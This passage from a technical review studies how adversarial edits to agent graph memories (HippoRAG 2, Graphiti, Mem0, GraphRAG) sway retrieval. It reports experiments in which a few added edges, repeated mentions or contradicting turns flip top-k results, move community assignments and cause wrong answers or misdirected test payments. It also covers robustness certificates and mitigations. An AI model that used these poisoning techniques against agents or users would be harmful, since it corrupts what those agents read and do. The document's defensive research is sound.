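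The guarantee requires a single restart node and deletions that affect only the edges leaving it. In a graph memory, deleting s–A also changes where walkers go when they leave A, so the contributions can change as edges are deleted. With several seeds, some walkers reach a passage without visiting the edited node, so the common factor no longer cancels. For HippoRAG 2, the method would therefore give good candidates to test, but a smaller set might exist.

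### The worst graph within a budget

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, allow edges to be added as well as deleted. They mark some edges as fixed and others as fragile, which means they could be added or removed. A local budget limits the changes to edges leaving each node, and a global budget limits the total. Marking more edges as fixed and running the method again would show how much protecting them helps.

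The method was developed to test whether edits to a graph could change the category that a classifier assigns to a node. In the classifiers studied, the margin between two categories is a weighted sum of personalised PageRank scores. One passage's lead over another is also such a sum, so the method also applies to retrieval. The random walker receives a reward of +1 for each visit to the rival passage and −1 for each visit to the selected one. The worst graph is the one that maximises the average reward.

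With local budgets only, they find it by policy iteration:

1. Start from any permitted graph.
2. Solve a system of linear equations for the value of each node, the total reward a walker who starts there can expect before the next restart.
3. For each fragile edge leaving a node, compare the value at its far end with the average value of the node's current neighbours. Including the edge helps if the far end is above this average, and leaving it out helps if the far end is below.
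4. At each node, choose the most helpful changes to the original graph that its budget allows.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the choices stay the same.

Suppose each connection in the four-node example is a pair of one-way edges, one in each direction, and an editor may change one edge leaving s. The editor wants to put B as far ahead of A as possible.

| Round | Edges leaving s | B's lead over A | Benefit of having s–B | Benefit of not having s–A |
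|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | to A and e | −0.111 | 1.56 | 0.67 |
| 1 | to A, e and B | 0.042 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| 2 | to e | 0.083 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The addition looks better at first. Once it is in place, the values change and the deletion looks better, so the method switches to the deletion and keeps it in the next round. Either edit causes a flip, but the deletion gives B twice the lead. A single pass from the original graph would have chosen the addition.

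Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that the result is exact. They also show that the best edits don't depend on where the walk restarts, so one computation for a pair of passages could be reused for every question involving that pair. Even with 10,000 fragile edges, their program finished in a few rounds, taking a few seconds.

A global budget makes the problem much harder, because each edit at one node leaves fewer for the others. The exact problem is then NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to solve it on large graphs. Bojchevski and Günnemann treat each fragile edge as an on-off choice, write the problem as a set of equations and inequalities, and replace the hardest constraints with looser linear ones, which gives a version that a computer can solve quickly. Its solution is at least as bad as the true worst case, so if the selected result stays ahead in that solution, no set of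 edits within the budget can displace it. If the selected result falls behind, the test is inconclusive, and one has to try the suggested edits on the real graph.

Their experiments also based each node's local budget on its number of edges. At one setting, a node with five or fewer edges could not change. That setting would be a poor choice for a graph memory, because a new edge takes the largest share from seeds with few edges.

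### Certifying a list of passages

A certificate is a proof that no edit within a stated budget changes the result. To certify a top-k list, the worst-case search would have to show that every selected passage still scores higher than every unselected one after any such edit. This method would also work for the original HippoRAG, because its passage scores are weighted sums of phrase scores.

Two-way edges are harder to handle, because adding one changes the choices at both ends. A cautious solution is to treat each as two one-way edges that an editor can change separately. The proof would remain valid because this still covers every graph that could occur, but it also covers some that couldn't, so some safe questions would fail the test. The method would also need a limit on edge weights, since the published version gives all edges the same weight. Like the guarantee based on restart weight,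 the certificate would hold only for a fixed set of passages and seeds.

Two recent papers cover parts of this problem. *RobustMask* (2025) defines certified top-K robustness as a guarantee that no document ranked below K can enter the top K. This guarantee suits a list of passages, but it covers word substitutions in documents, not edits to a graph. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) covers changes to a graph, but it certifies a predicted category. It divides the graph into subgraphs and has a classifier vote on each. The prediction cannot change as long as the size of the edit is below about half the winning category's lead in votes. Voting on passages might work in a similar way, but splitting a memory's graph could break the two-hop paths that the walk is meant to follow.

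The budget should reflect what editors can do. Many can add edges but not delete other people's. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) extends existing graph certificates so that insertions and deletions can count differently toward the budget. A memory's operator could then give deletions a high weight and insertions a low one, and perhaps certify more questions than with a single limit on both.

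## What experiments on PageRank-based memories have found

Few groups have measured how edits affect memories that rank by personalised PageRank, and Fei and colleagues did most of the detailed work. In the experiments so far, random damage did little harm unless it was extensive, but six well-placed edges of ordinary weight changed the top five results for between a third and a half of questions. Most of those changes did not affect the answer.

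### Random damage

Liu and colleagues tested their retrieval system, A2RAG, after randomly deleting up to 40% of the graph's nodes and every edge attached to them. They left the text unchanged. An edge remains only if both its nodes remain, so deleting 40% of the nodes leaves about 36% of the edges. The table gives recall@5 on 200 questions from each benchmark.

| Nodes deleted | A2RAG, HotpotQA | Text search, HotpotQA | A2RAG, 2Wiki | Text search, 2Wiki |
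|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 54.2 |
| 40% | 59.7 | 58.0 | 55.4 | 53.4 |

A2RAG lost about 14 points on each benchmark when nearly two-thirds of the edges were removed. This eliminated almost all of its advantage over plain text search, but it didn't fall below text search because it still takes its facts from the passages. LightRAG, which relies more on the graph's contents, lost about 23 points. Text search doesn't use the graph, so its drop of about a point is presumably noise, and differences of that size in the other columns mean little.

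The A2RAG experiment is only partly a test of PageRank. A2RAG first searches the direct neighbours of the entities in the question, then short paths between those entities, and runs personalised PageRank only if both searches find too little. On the intact graph, 13% of HotpotQA questions and 15% of 2Wiki questions ended at the PageRank stage. The share probably rises as nodes are removed and the local searches fail more often, but most of the measured loss may still come from the two earlier stages.

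Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *GraphRAG-LTM*. They used personalised PageRank on 7,405 HotpotQA questions and randomly deleted up to 5% of the triples in each question's evidence graph, the part of the graph the question draws on. Answer F1 fell from 50.12 to 49.96. Retrieval F1, which compares the retrieved sentences with those the benchmark marks as needed, fell from 29.62 to 29.59.

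We would expect such a small loss even if many questions depend on a single edge. Deleting 5% of edges at random leaves any particular edge in place 95% of the time, and a question that needs two particular edges keeps both about 90% of the time. The average therefore barely changes, although the few questions that lose an edge they need may fail completely.

### Cutting bridges

Tang and colleagues also deleted triples they call bridges. A bridge connects two entities that are each central to some document, so a search can follow it from one document to another. They did most of this work in a different pipeline, KG2RAG, which doesn't use PageRank. KG2RAG retrieves the ten passages most similar to the question, collects the triples attached to them, follows the graph to further passages, and has a separate model rerank the results.

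In some tests they also changed the question, replacing up to five words while keeping its meaning similar, as measured by an encoder. The table shows HotpotQA results for both pipelines. Its altered questions are the stronger kind, for which they used the retriever's internal gradients to choose the replacement words.

| Change | KG2RAG, answer F1 | KG2RAG, retrieval F1 | PageRank, answer F1 | PageRank, retrieval F1 |
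|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 38.3 | 50.1 | 29.6 |
| Random triples deleted | 55.3 | 38.4 | 50.0 | 29.6 |
| Bridges deleted | 52.8 | 37.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Question altered | 28.6 | 33.5 | 28.0 | 26.9 |
| Question altered and bridges deleted | 27.4 | 31.8 | 27.3 | 25.9 |

In the KG2RAG pipeline, deleting bridges lowered answer F1 by 3.0 points, while deleting the same number of triples at random lowered it by 0.5. With more deletions, bridge deletion stayed more harmful than random deletion, though the effect levelled off. Each evidence graph contains only a few bridges, and once those are gone, the method deletes ordinary triples to reach the required number.

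Deleting bridges did more damage when the search had already started badly. Tang and colleagues tried a milder alteration of the question, for which they looked only at how the results were ranked. By itself it hardly changed retrieval F1, which went from 38.3 to 37.9. Deleting bridges as well lowered F1 to 31.3, a further drop of 6.6 points, whereas the same deletions lowered it by 1.3 points with the original question. Their explanation is that after a poor start the graph can still lead the search back to the right passages, and that it does so through the bridges. Within KG2RAG, adding the deletions lowered retrieval F1 further than the altered question did alone in all 18 combinations of benchmark, retriever and language model.

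There is less evidence about bridge deletion for PageRank. The only tests that deleted bridges also strongly altered the question. The altered question alone lowered answer F1 by 22 points but retrieval F1 by less than 3, so much of the loss probably came from the model reading a distorted question. Deleting bridges as well lowered answer F1 by a further 0.6 points and retrieval F1 by 1.0, but after such a large initial drop, these tests show little about the effect of the missing edges. The 3-point loss from bridge deletion alone was measured on KG2RAG, and PageRank might lose more or less.

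These deletions are also far from the worst case. Tang and colleagues chose bridges at random from each evidence graph, without checking which ones supported the ranking of a passage near the cut-off. And because they rounded the deletion budget down, a question with fewer than 20 triples in its evidence graph lost none.

### Adding six edges

Fei and colleagues added edges instead of deleting them, and tested HippoRAG 2 itself. On four graphs, they added six edges for each question, with weights of at most 1, and compared the top five results before and after. Excluding questions that fall back to embedding search, the top five changed for 32% to 50% of questions, depending on the graph.

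In a MuSiQue graph that the group described in June 2026, the median edge weight was 1 and the median node strength (the total weight of a node's edges) was 4. If an edge of weight 1 is added to a seed node of that strength, it receives a fifth of the node's outgoing PageRank mass.

Making the edges 16 times heavier only slightly more than doubled the flip rate on the 1,000-question HotpotQA graph, which fits the saturation described earlier. On 18 MuSiQue questions that the group had selected as easy to move, adding more edges also changed the selection, in as many as 94% of trials. These edges had weights up to 2, which is ordinary given that some edges in the unedited graph had a weight of 4.

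The flip condition predicted which questions would change. Flips were rare while x, the ratio of the capture to the remaining gap, was below 1, and the rate rose abruptly once x reached 1. The predictions recorded in advance also ranked the questions almost perfectly. Together, these results strongly support the idea that a question's exposure depends on the mass at its seeds and the size of its gap, regardless of the subject of its passages.

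To check whether the result depended on a single extraction model, the group built graphs with other models and found the same pattern. The questions at risk probably differ between graphs, so an operator who changes the extraction model would need to recompute the ratios.

### Adding only text

Fei and colleagues tested what someone who can submit only text could do. They added short passages to the memory and let HippoRAG 2 extract the edges as usual. On 73 of 200 questions (36.5%), the top five passages changed even though none of the added passages was among them.

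In June, the same group had reported no hidden harm from added text. They had tested 35 cases, and in all of them the memory comfortably retrieved the gold passage before the text was added. Afterward, it failed to retrieve the gold passage in three cases. The answer stayed correct in one of these. In the other two it became wrong, but the added text was in the model's prompt, so anyone who inspected the prompt could have found it.

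Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the two tests count. The 36.5% includes every hidden change in the top five, even when one irrelevant passage replaced another. The June test counted a case only if the gold passage dropped out, the answer became wrong and the added text stayed out of the prompt. The June additions often had an effect by the looser standard too, changing the top k in 29 of 36 runs.

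The later work also tested answers, and added text turned 8 of 140 correct answers (5.7%) wrong. If hidden harm had been that common in June, there would still have been about a 1 in 8 chance of finding none in 35 cases, so the first result could have been luck. But the group ran a second June test, with text tuned to match the question's entities more closely, and again found no hidden harm in 104 attempts. At a rate of 5.7%, the chance of that is only about 1 in 450. The kind of text probably made a difference. Fei and colleagues noticed in June that text strong enough to move the ranking tended to enter the top five itself, where it was visible.

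Another June result had already suggested hidden harm. The group had a tool return misleading text, which HippoRAG 2 processed like any other passage. About 2.4% of the answers went wrong, and in 615 cases the agent never cited the tool's text. However, that is close to the variation between runs, so this was weak evidence at the time.

### Wrong answers and misdirected transfers

To find out how much these changes affect an agent's work, Fei and colleagues took questions that the agent answered correctly on the original graph, added edges chosen with knowledge of the correct answer, and asked the questions again. In some tests they turned the question into a payment task, in which the agent had to work out who the recipient was and record a transfer in a test ledger that involved no real money and didn't allow corrections.

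One of these questions asks where the ice hockey team captained by Zdeno Chára is based. The correct recipient is "Boston, Massachusetts", but after the edit the agent recorded a transfer to the Boston Bruins, the team rather than its location. The mistake is plausible, and every passage the agent had read was genuine.

The next table gives the results without any defence. The last row is the text-only test from above.

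| Test | Correct before the edit | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA questions | 228 | 3.1% |
| MuSiQue questions | 54 | 19.8% |
| LoCoMo questions, ten conversations | about 585 | 13% in the median conversation |
| Transfers, one agent | 499 | 22 (4.4%) |
| Transfers, shared memory | 132 | 14 (10.6%) |
| Questions, added text only | 140 | 8 (5.7%) |

The 95% intervals are 1.5% to 5.0% for HotpotQA, 12.4% to 28.4% for MuSiQue and 2.0% to 7.4% for the 499 transfers. All three exclude zero, but the MuSiQue interval is the widest, and the true rate could be well below or above the one in the table. The group's June counts for the two transfer tests were somewhat higher, at 28 and 17.

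In the shared-memory test, one agent adds the edges and another agent, which had no part in the edits, later makes the transfer. For the question "Who was born first, Karen Joy Fowler or Bruce Chatwin?", the second agent should have paid Chatwin but paid Fowler. Gold hit@5 would not detect this kind of harm, because the gold passage had only moved from first place to second and the model still read it. The error must have come from the new order or from a change among the other four passages.

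The group examined 11 harmful cases from the June run of the shared-memory test. Seven transfers named a real but wrong recipient. The other four were malformed, so a payment system would probably reject them.

One edit to a conversation memory can affect questions about very different times. In one LoCoMo example, an edit harmed answers whose evidence came from sessions 6, 10, 11, 13 and 18 of the conversation. The new edge stays in the graph, so it can affect any later question whose walk puts enough probability on one of the nodes the edge connects.

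Edits caused nearly as many wrong answers without the extreme assumption that the editor already knows the correct answer. In June, Fei and colleagues also tried edits based only on what the memory currently returns. On the 228 HotpotQA questions, these made 4.0% of answers wrong, compared with 4.8% for the fully informed edits, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The type of edit mattered more. In a smaller June test, three weaker types, including merging entities, made at most 3.2% of answers wrong, compared with 9.0% for edges placed directly.

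The flip condition also identified the questions whose answers were at risk. No answer went wrong in the 316 trials with x below 1, while 8.1% (about 111) went wrong in the 1,372 trials with x above 1. Even if those 316 trials were independent, the true failure rate for x below 1 could be as high as 1%, and they aren't fully independent because some share a question or a graph. Still, a question with a large boundary gap seems much safer than one with a small gap.

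### Why most flips leave the answer intact

Above the step, a flip was almost certain, but about 92% of the answers stayed correct, probably mainly because the passage needed for the answer (the gold passage) stayed in the top five. Fei and colleagues found in June that the gold passage usually ranks first when the agent answers a question correctly on the original graph. The new edges then tend to bring a wrong passage into the top five and push out one from the bottom of the list, so the model only has to ignore one more distraction.

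The model may also know the answer already. In tests by Liu and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini gave exactly the right answer to 21.3% of HotpotQA questions and 17.8% of 2Wiki questions without any passages. Losing the gold passage may do no harm on such questions. Benchmarks built from encyclopaedia articles therefore make a memory look more robust than it would be when it stores facts the model can't have learned in training, such as what a user said last March.

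The higher rates on MuSiQue fit this explanation. The later passages in its chains get most of their mass through the graph, so redirecting it can remove them from the results, and the model is unlikely to guess their contents. On 2Wiki, which also has many two-step questions, 10.8% of the answers to 34 questions went wrong in June, about midway between that month's rates for HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

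LoCoMo's rates are high too, although its questions are about everyday conversation. Fei and colleagues suggest that the evidence is scattered across sessions, so retrieving the needed turns depends more on the walk. The model also has no outside knowledge of these conversations, which may matter just as much. For example, its training would not help it say how Melanie felt while watching a meteor shower if the turn where she talks about it drops out of the top five.

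The low rates apply to a single small edit. When the group kept adding edges aimed at one target on MuSiQue, the share of wrong answers rose to 72% after 16 additions. A memory that accepts edits for months without review could therefore give far more wrong answers than the table shows, even if each addition has little effect.

### Graph size, ordinary errors and stronger models

All these graphs are small compared with what a busy agent might accumulate, and their passages come from collections built around the benchmarks' questions. The effects of edits in a larger store are hard to predict. More passages on similar topics would probably narrow the score gaps near the cut-off and make flips more common, but they would also give the model more places to find the same fact.

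The June results hint that harm falls as the graph grows. On HotpotQA, the share of wrong answers fell from 9.0% with a graph built for 80 questions to 4.8% with one built for 400. But the larger test counted an answer as wrong only if two automatic judges agreed, while the smaller test used one judge, and this difference alone would lower the rate. On MuSiQue, the share fell from 38% to 20%, but the 38% figure comes from only 17 questions.

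The agent also made many mistakes on the original graph. In the single-agent test, it failed on 401 of the 900 transfers it attempted, and the edits added 22 more errors. This suggests that sensitivity to small edits is a minor source of error compared with extraction, retrieval and reasoning when updates are ordinary and nobody is choosing the edges. The sensitivity is more worrying when a writer can choose which answer to disturb, because the average error rate doesn't limit what happens to one chosen question.

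Part of that high error rate comes from the models. Fei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to answer and a 7-billion-parameter model to extract the graph. Tang and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters for their main results. Current models are much stronger and would probably recover from more flips, because they either know more or notice that something is missing. Random variation in the answering model doesn't seem to explain the harm. An edit still made 6.5% of HotpotQA answers go wrong (interval 0.7% to 14.4%) when the group raised the temperature to 0.7.

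Even a recent large model's answers depend on which five passages it receives. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PAGE-RAG*, paired HippoRAG 2 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and got an answer F1 of 39.2 on MuSiQue. When they filtered HippoRAG 2's results to choose better passages for the same model, without editing the graph, the score rose to 42.9.

Nobody outside Fei and colleagues' group seems to have repeated the edge additions on HippoRAG 2. Tang and colleagues' work is the closest independent check, but their PageRank results cover only random deletions and deletions combined with an altered question. The arithmetic behind the flips is easy to verify, and anyone with a copy of HippoRAG 2 could check the flip rates by running the walk with and without the added edges. The rates of harm are less certain because they depend on the questions, the answering model and the judges as well as the graph.

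## Which ranking methods small edits can and cannot sway

Personalised PageRank is one of several ways to choose what an agent reads from a graph memory. Graphiti, for example, offers a choice of ranking methods over the same stored facts, so an edit can change the results under one setting and do nothing under another. Fei and colleagues sort ranking methods with two questions:

1. Can the graph's structure, or a limit on the number of candidates, decide what enters the pool that the method ranks?
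2. Can the part of the score that comes from the graph keep growing as someone adds edges?

A method is closed if both answers are no, and exposed if either is yes. Exposure means only that an edit could change the top k results for some questions, and the number depends on the gaps between scores.

### Why the closed case is safe

Suppose a text search picks the candidate pool, and each candidate's score is a content score plus a structural bonus between 0 and B. Let g be the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th highest content scores.

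1. An edit to the edges changes no text, so the pool and the content scores stay the same.
2. After the edit, each of the k candidates with the best content scores still scores at least as much as the k-th content score.
3. Any other candidate scores at most the next content score plus B.
4. If B is smaller than g, all of the first k candidates therefore stay ahead of all the others.

If a ranking method adds a graph-based bonus of at most B to each candidate's content score, an edit can change the top k results only if B is at least g, the gap between the k-th content score and the next. This is true however many edges the edit adds. If the k-th content score is 0.74 and the next is 0.70, a method with a maximum bonus of 0.03 returns the same results after one added edge or ten thousand. With a maximum bonus of 0.1, the results might change.

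GAAMA is a borderline case. It adds a PageRank score with a weight of 0.1 to similarity, so the bonus can't exceed 0.1. But as Paul and colleagues describe it, the program also follows edges for two steps from its 40 seeds and adds any nodes it finds to the pool, so an edit can change which nodes are considered. These extra nodes are still ranked mainly by similarity, and they score lower on it than everything the similarity search found. As long as that search has found enough candidates to fill the list, an edit can displace a result only if its lead in similarity is 0.1 or less. That may be true of many results, because neighbouring similarity scores are often close.

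### Ten methods compared

The table shows the answers to the two questions for ten methods, assuming that an edit adds no text that could be retrieved because of its wording.

| Method | Can structure or a size limit admit candidates? | Can the structural score keep growing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search (Mem0's default) | No | It has none | Closed |
| Reciprocal-rank fusion (Graphiti's default) | No | It has none | Closed |
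| Node distance (Graphiti) | No | No, distance has a minimum | Closed |
| Passage selection in LightRAG | Not through a relation without a source | No | Closed |
| Similarity plus PageRank (GAAMA) | Yes | No, the bonus is at most 0.1 | Exposed where scores are close |
| Graph search in Mem0 | Yes, and it has a cap | No | Exposed at the cap |
| Personalised PageRank (HippoRAG 2) | Yes | No, scores sum to 1 | Exposed |
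| Leiden communities (Graphiti) | Yes | Yes | Exposed |
| Relationship count (Microsoft GraphRAG) | No | Yes | Exposed |
| Mention count (Graphiti) | No | Yes | Exposed |

HippoRAG 2 shows why the first question is needed. A passage's walk mass can never exceed 1, and the mass gained from a new edge levels off as the edge's weight increases. But the walk ranks every passage in the store, with no text search to limit the candidates, so a passage that barely resembles the query can reach the top five through its edges.

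### Methods that ignore the edges

Vector search compares only embeddings, so edges can't affect it. When Fei and colleagues added a relation to Mem0 under its default search, Mem0 stored the relation and returned the same top k results as before.

Reciprocal-rank fusion combines the results of two searches, one by embedding and one by BM25. A result's score is the sum of 1 divided by its rank in each list, according to Zep's *Searching the Graph*. A fact that ranks first by embedding and fourth by BM25 scores 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, which beats a fact that ranks second in both lists and scores 1. The calculation doesn't use the graph's edges. Fei and colleagues added between 78 and 99 edges to a Graphiti memory and found no change in the facts, the prompt or the answer on any of eight questions. Eight questions would be weak evidence alone, but the result also follows from the formula.

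One search option in Graphiti can remove this protection. Zep's *How do you search a Knowledge Graph?* describes a breadth-first search that starts from the first results, or from nodes the developer names, and follows edges to find more candidates. With this option on, the graph's structure can affect which candidates are found, even though the final ranking uses only text. An operator therefore has to check the whole search configuration, not just the ranking method, to tell whether edits can affect the results.

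LightRAG finds the entities that match a question and collects the passages it extracted them from. Adding a relation with no source passage contributes nothing to this collection, and none of 36 such additions changed which passages LightRAG selected. A relation that names a source passage can bring that passage into the prompt, but the relation's text comes with it, so anyone who inspects the prompt can see both.

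### Node distance, the hard example

Graphiti's node-distance method reorders the results of a text search by the number of edges between each result and a chosen centre node. In one of Zep's examples, an ordinary search about wool shoes lists a product description ahead of the fact that Jane bought a pair. With Jane as the centre node, her purchase comes first and her wool allergy second.

Fei and colleagues found that edits did not change this method's top ten on any of the 430 questions they tested. If the questions were independent, the true rate of change would be below about 0.7%. Edits had this little effect even though the method depends heavily on the graph, scoring 0.63 on the measure of reliance described earlier, compared with 0.24 for PageRank.

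The text search limits what an edit can do, because a new edge can't add a fact to the pool the search returns. A fact attached to the centre node already has the smallest possible distance, so new edges can bring other facts equally close but not closer. In the group's earlier test, edits reordered the results on three of eight questions but pushed out no needed facts.

The needed facts in that earlier test were attached to the centre node, the most favourable position. The proof gives less protection to a fact two steps away, because ranking by distance can override a lead in content score. Suppose the text search finds 20 candidates and the agent reads ten. If new edges bring ten other candidates to within one step of the centre, the agent no longer reads the fact two steps away. Ranking by node distance is safest when the agent reads every candidate, since an edit can then change only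 their order.

### Leiden communities

Graphiti can also group its entities into communities and give the model a summary of each relevant one. Leiden, a widely used clustering algorithm, looks for groups with more edges inside them than chance would produce. It does so by maximising a score called modularity:

Q = (1/2m) Σ_ij [w_ij − str(i) str(j)/2m] δ_ij

Here m is the total weight of all edges, and δ_ij is 1 if nodes i and j are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The fraction inside the brackets is the expected weight between i and j if edges were placed at random while each node kept its strength.

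Moving an entity to another community raises modularity (Q) when its edges to the new community outweigh its edges to the old one, after subtracting the expected weight from each. In a large graph the expected weights are usually small, so the extra edge weight needed to move an entity is roughly its edge weight into its own community minus its edge weight into the other. For example, an entity with two edges of weight 1 to its own community and one to another needs more than one extra unit of weight to move, so adding one edge of weight 1 to the other community makes a near tie and adding two moves the entity.

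Real thresholds are about this low. Fei and colleagues found that the median entity needed at most two added edges to change communities. Text alone can supply these edges. They added ordinary turns from one speaker to ten LoCoMo conversations and then ran Leiden again. The median threshold was a weight of 1.5. No entity changed communities in the 69 trials where the additions fell short of the predicted threshold, while 45 of 51 did when the additions reached it.

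Moving an entity to another community can replace the whole summary the model reads, so the effect doesn't fade gradually as it does with distance in PageRank. But the change appears only after the program updates the communities. Zep describes building communities as an optional step that developers run after they build the graph, with a setting to update communities as new material arrives.

Leiden can also give different communities from one run to the next on the same unedited graph. Hossain and Sarıyüce (2026), in *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG*, argue that this is unavoidable in sparse knowledge graphs, where most entities have few edges. Moving one such entity to another community barely changes Q, so many groupings score almost equally well, and random choices in the algorithm decide among them. An experiment on how edits change communities therefore needs repeated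 runs on the unedited graph as a control.

Their formal theorem is stronger than this and appears to be wrong as stated. It implies that the number of near-optimal groupings grows at least exponentially with the number of entities that have few edges. For ten hubs joined in a ring, each with 99 other nodes attached only to it, the theorem implies at least 2⁴⁹⁵ groupings within just over 0.002 of the best score. But detaching one outer node from its hub's group lowers the score by about 0.001, and merging two hubs' groups lowers it much more. Only groupings that move at most two outer nodes qualify, and there are fewer than a hundred million of those. The practical warning still holds, because earlier work on metabolic networks found high-scoring groupings that differed in their largest groups.

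Hossain and Sarıyüce suggest grouping by k-cores instead. A k-core is a connected part of the graph in which every node has at least k neighbours within that part. The same graph always gives the same k-cores, which removes the random variation between runs. A few edits can still change the cores of a disproportionate number of nodes, although Hossain and Sarıyüce say otherwise. In a chain of 100 nodes, no node belongs to a 2-core, but adding one edge between the two ends puts all 100 in a 2-core.

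### Counts and caps

Microsoft GraphRAG's local search begins by matching entities to the question. According to Bertelsmann's *How Microsoft GraphRAG Works Step by Step*, every passage that contains a matched entity becomes a candidate, and GraphRAG sorts them because the model can read only a limited amount of text. It ranks passages about the same entity by how many of that entity's relationships they support, with the most first.

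That count has no upper limit. Suppose one passage supports three of an entity's relationships and another supports two. If someone adds two relationships and credits them to the second passage, that passage now leads four to three, although neither passage has changed. If there is room for only one, the model now reads the second passage instead of the first. Ordinary variation between extraction runs could have the same effect.

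Graphiti's mention count ranks facts by how many stored episodes, such as conversation turns, mention them, on the assumption that people return to what matters. But a writer can raise a fact's rank by repeating it, and with enough repetition the fact can eventually overcome any lead. Zep, the company behind Graphiti, has since narrowed the method in its own service. Its older interface let developers choose mention count without listing any episodes, but Zep now requires a list and counts only mentions in those episodes. If the list has five episodes, a fact can score at most five, and repetition elsewhere has no effect.

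Mem0's graph search has a different weak point, which is its limit on how many relations it ranks. It matches the question to entities, collects up to 100 of their relations, and returns the five with the highest BM25 scores. The edges don't affect those scores, but once an entity has more than 100 relations, some are never ranked.

Fei and colleagues tested this on 120 stored relations. No needed relation dropped out unnoticed while the total stayed below the cap. Most of the targets were already above the cap, and for those targets the loss grew with the number of additions.

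| Relations added | Needed relation left the pool, targets above the cap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 3.9% |
| 20 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 21.8% |
| 100 or more | 50% |

A busy user could cause the same loss by accident. The entity that represents the user may gain hundreds of relations over a few months, and each new relation makes the search slightly more likely to omit an old but important one.

### Wrong answers outside PageRank

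In the mention-count test, Fei and colleagues started with 66 questions that the agent had answered correctly. After they added repeated mentions of competing facts, the agent got 70% of them wrong. That is far above the rates for a single small edit under PageRank, but it applies only to memories that rank by mention count. Developers have to choose that ranking, since Graphiti's default, reciprocal-rank fusion, ignores mention counts.

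When a search is limited to current facts, expiry can remove a fact under any ranking method, whatever its content score. In Graphiti, one contradicting turn expired the needed fact on 158 of 187 targets (84%). The proof above doesn't cover this because it assumes that the pool stays the same. Zep offers the restriction to current facts as a filter, so a search without the filter can still find the old fact. The memory should expire a fact when the contradiction is true, so the 84% measures how readily Graphiti applies a correction as well as how easily a false contradiction can remove a fact.

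For Leiden communities, the measured harm depends heavily on which questions the test includes. In June 2026, the group chose 38 questions that the agent could answer from a community summary. Added edges moved the needed entity to another community in 35 cases, and 29 answers went wrong. A later test used 748 LoCoMo questions without selecting the easy ones.

| Memory | Needed entity's community shown | Correct answers |
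|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.5% | 10.7% |
| Six edges added | 51.3% | 10.4% |
| Three conversation turns added | 53.1% | 12.0% |

The edits removed the needed community from about a third of the prompts, but accuracy didn't measurably change because it was already low. The summaries leave out so much detail that the model seldom answered correctly even when given the right one. An operator who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that this memory was robust.

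### What closed methods give up

Ranking by text alone is the simplest way to avoid all this, but the agent may then miss evidence that shares no wording with the question. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that *graph-based retrieval* recovers such evidence by following relations between people, events and dates, though following too many relations fills the prompt with irrelevant material. In the Alhandra question, node distance can't bring back the passage about the town if the text search leaves it out of the pool, no matter how short the passage's path to Alhandra is.

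A larger pool would help, but it would also give edits more influence. If the pool holds 200 passages and the agent reads five, the passage about the town is more likely to be among the candidates, and its short path to Alhandra can then move it into the top five. A new edge could move any other candidate up in the same way.

Switching to a ranking method that small graph edits cannot sway hurts retrieval more on some questions than on others. HippoRAG lost much of its recall on 2WikiMultiHopQA without its PageRank walk. On long chat histories, though, BM25 slightly beat Chen and colleagues' PageRank version, so an agent that mostly answers questions about past conversations may lose little by ranking on text alone.

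## Making the ranking less sensitive

An operator can change how a memory computes its ranking without knowing who added which edge. The options include restarting the walk more often, reweighting or removing edges, mixing in text similarity, and capping how much score can pass through an edge. Most come from work on retrieval accuracy, and the published results mainly show whether a method finds more of the needed passages. Researchers have tested two remedies against edits, more frequent restarts and protected edges, but for node classification rather than passage retrieval.

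The four-node example gives a quick check on each remedy. Passage A ranks first until someone adds an edge of weight 1 between the seed s and passage B. A useful remedy should at least sometimes keep A first after that edge is added.

### Restarting more often

Raising the restart probability α keeps walkers closer to the seeds, so an edit moves less probability mass. The table shows the effect in the example. The last column gives the smallest weight at which the new edge ranks B first.

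| α | A's lead before the edit | Total change in scores | B's lead after the edit | Smallest weight that flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.060 | 0.235 | 0.092 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.187 | 0.034 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.043 | 0.059 | 0.002 | 0.95 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the total change by about two-thirds, but it also cuts A's original lead by more than half, and B still overtakes. In fact, an edge of weight 1 flips the result at every α strictly between 0 and 1. Before the edit, A's score is [2 − (1−α)²]/(1−α) times B's, which is always more than 1. Afterwards, A and B each receive a third of the mass that leaves the seed, and B also receives some from the entity e. Solving the equations gives

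π(B) = 2/(1+α) · π(A)

so B is ahead for any α below 1.

A higher α helps against lighter edges. An edge of weight 0.5 puts B first at α = 0.15 but not at α = 0.5, because a higher α shortens the walks and B's second route, through e, then counts for less. But the weight needed to put B first never rises above 1, the weight of the seed's edge to A.

Bojchevski and Günnemann got better results when they classified nodes. More frequent restarts let them certify many more nodes and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%, so they recommend restarting as often as accuracy allows. In their classifier, the walk for each node restarts at that node, so frequent restarts make its predicted category depend more on its own attributes and less on its edges. The walk in the example restarts at an entity, which favours neither passage. Short walks can also harm retrieval more, because multi-hop questions depend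 on walks of at least two steps. When α rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance that a walker takes at least two steps before restarting falls from 25% to 1%.

### Restart weight on passages

Restarts protect a passage better when some of them land on it. Suppose A gets 20% of the restart weight because its text resembles the question, and s keeps the other 80%. With α = 0.5, A scores 5.6/29 after the edit and B scores 3.6/29, so A stays first. The new edge would need a weight of about 2.1 to put B first, up from 0.68. A would need more than half of the restart weight to stay first no matter how heavy that edge became.

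This makes the ranking rely less on the edges and more on text similarity. If the new edge is a correct update and B contains the answer, the same 20% keeps the wrong passage ranked first.

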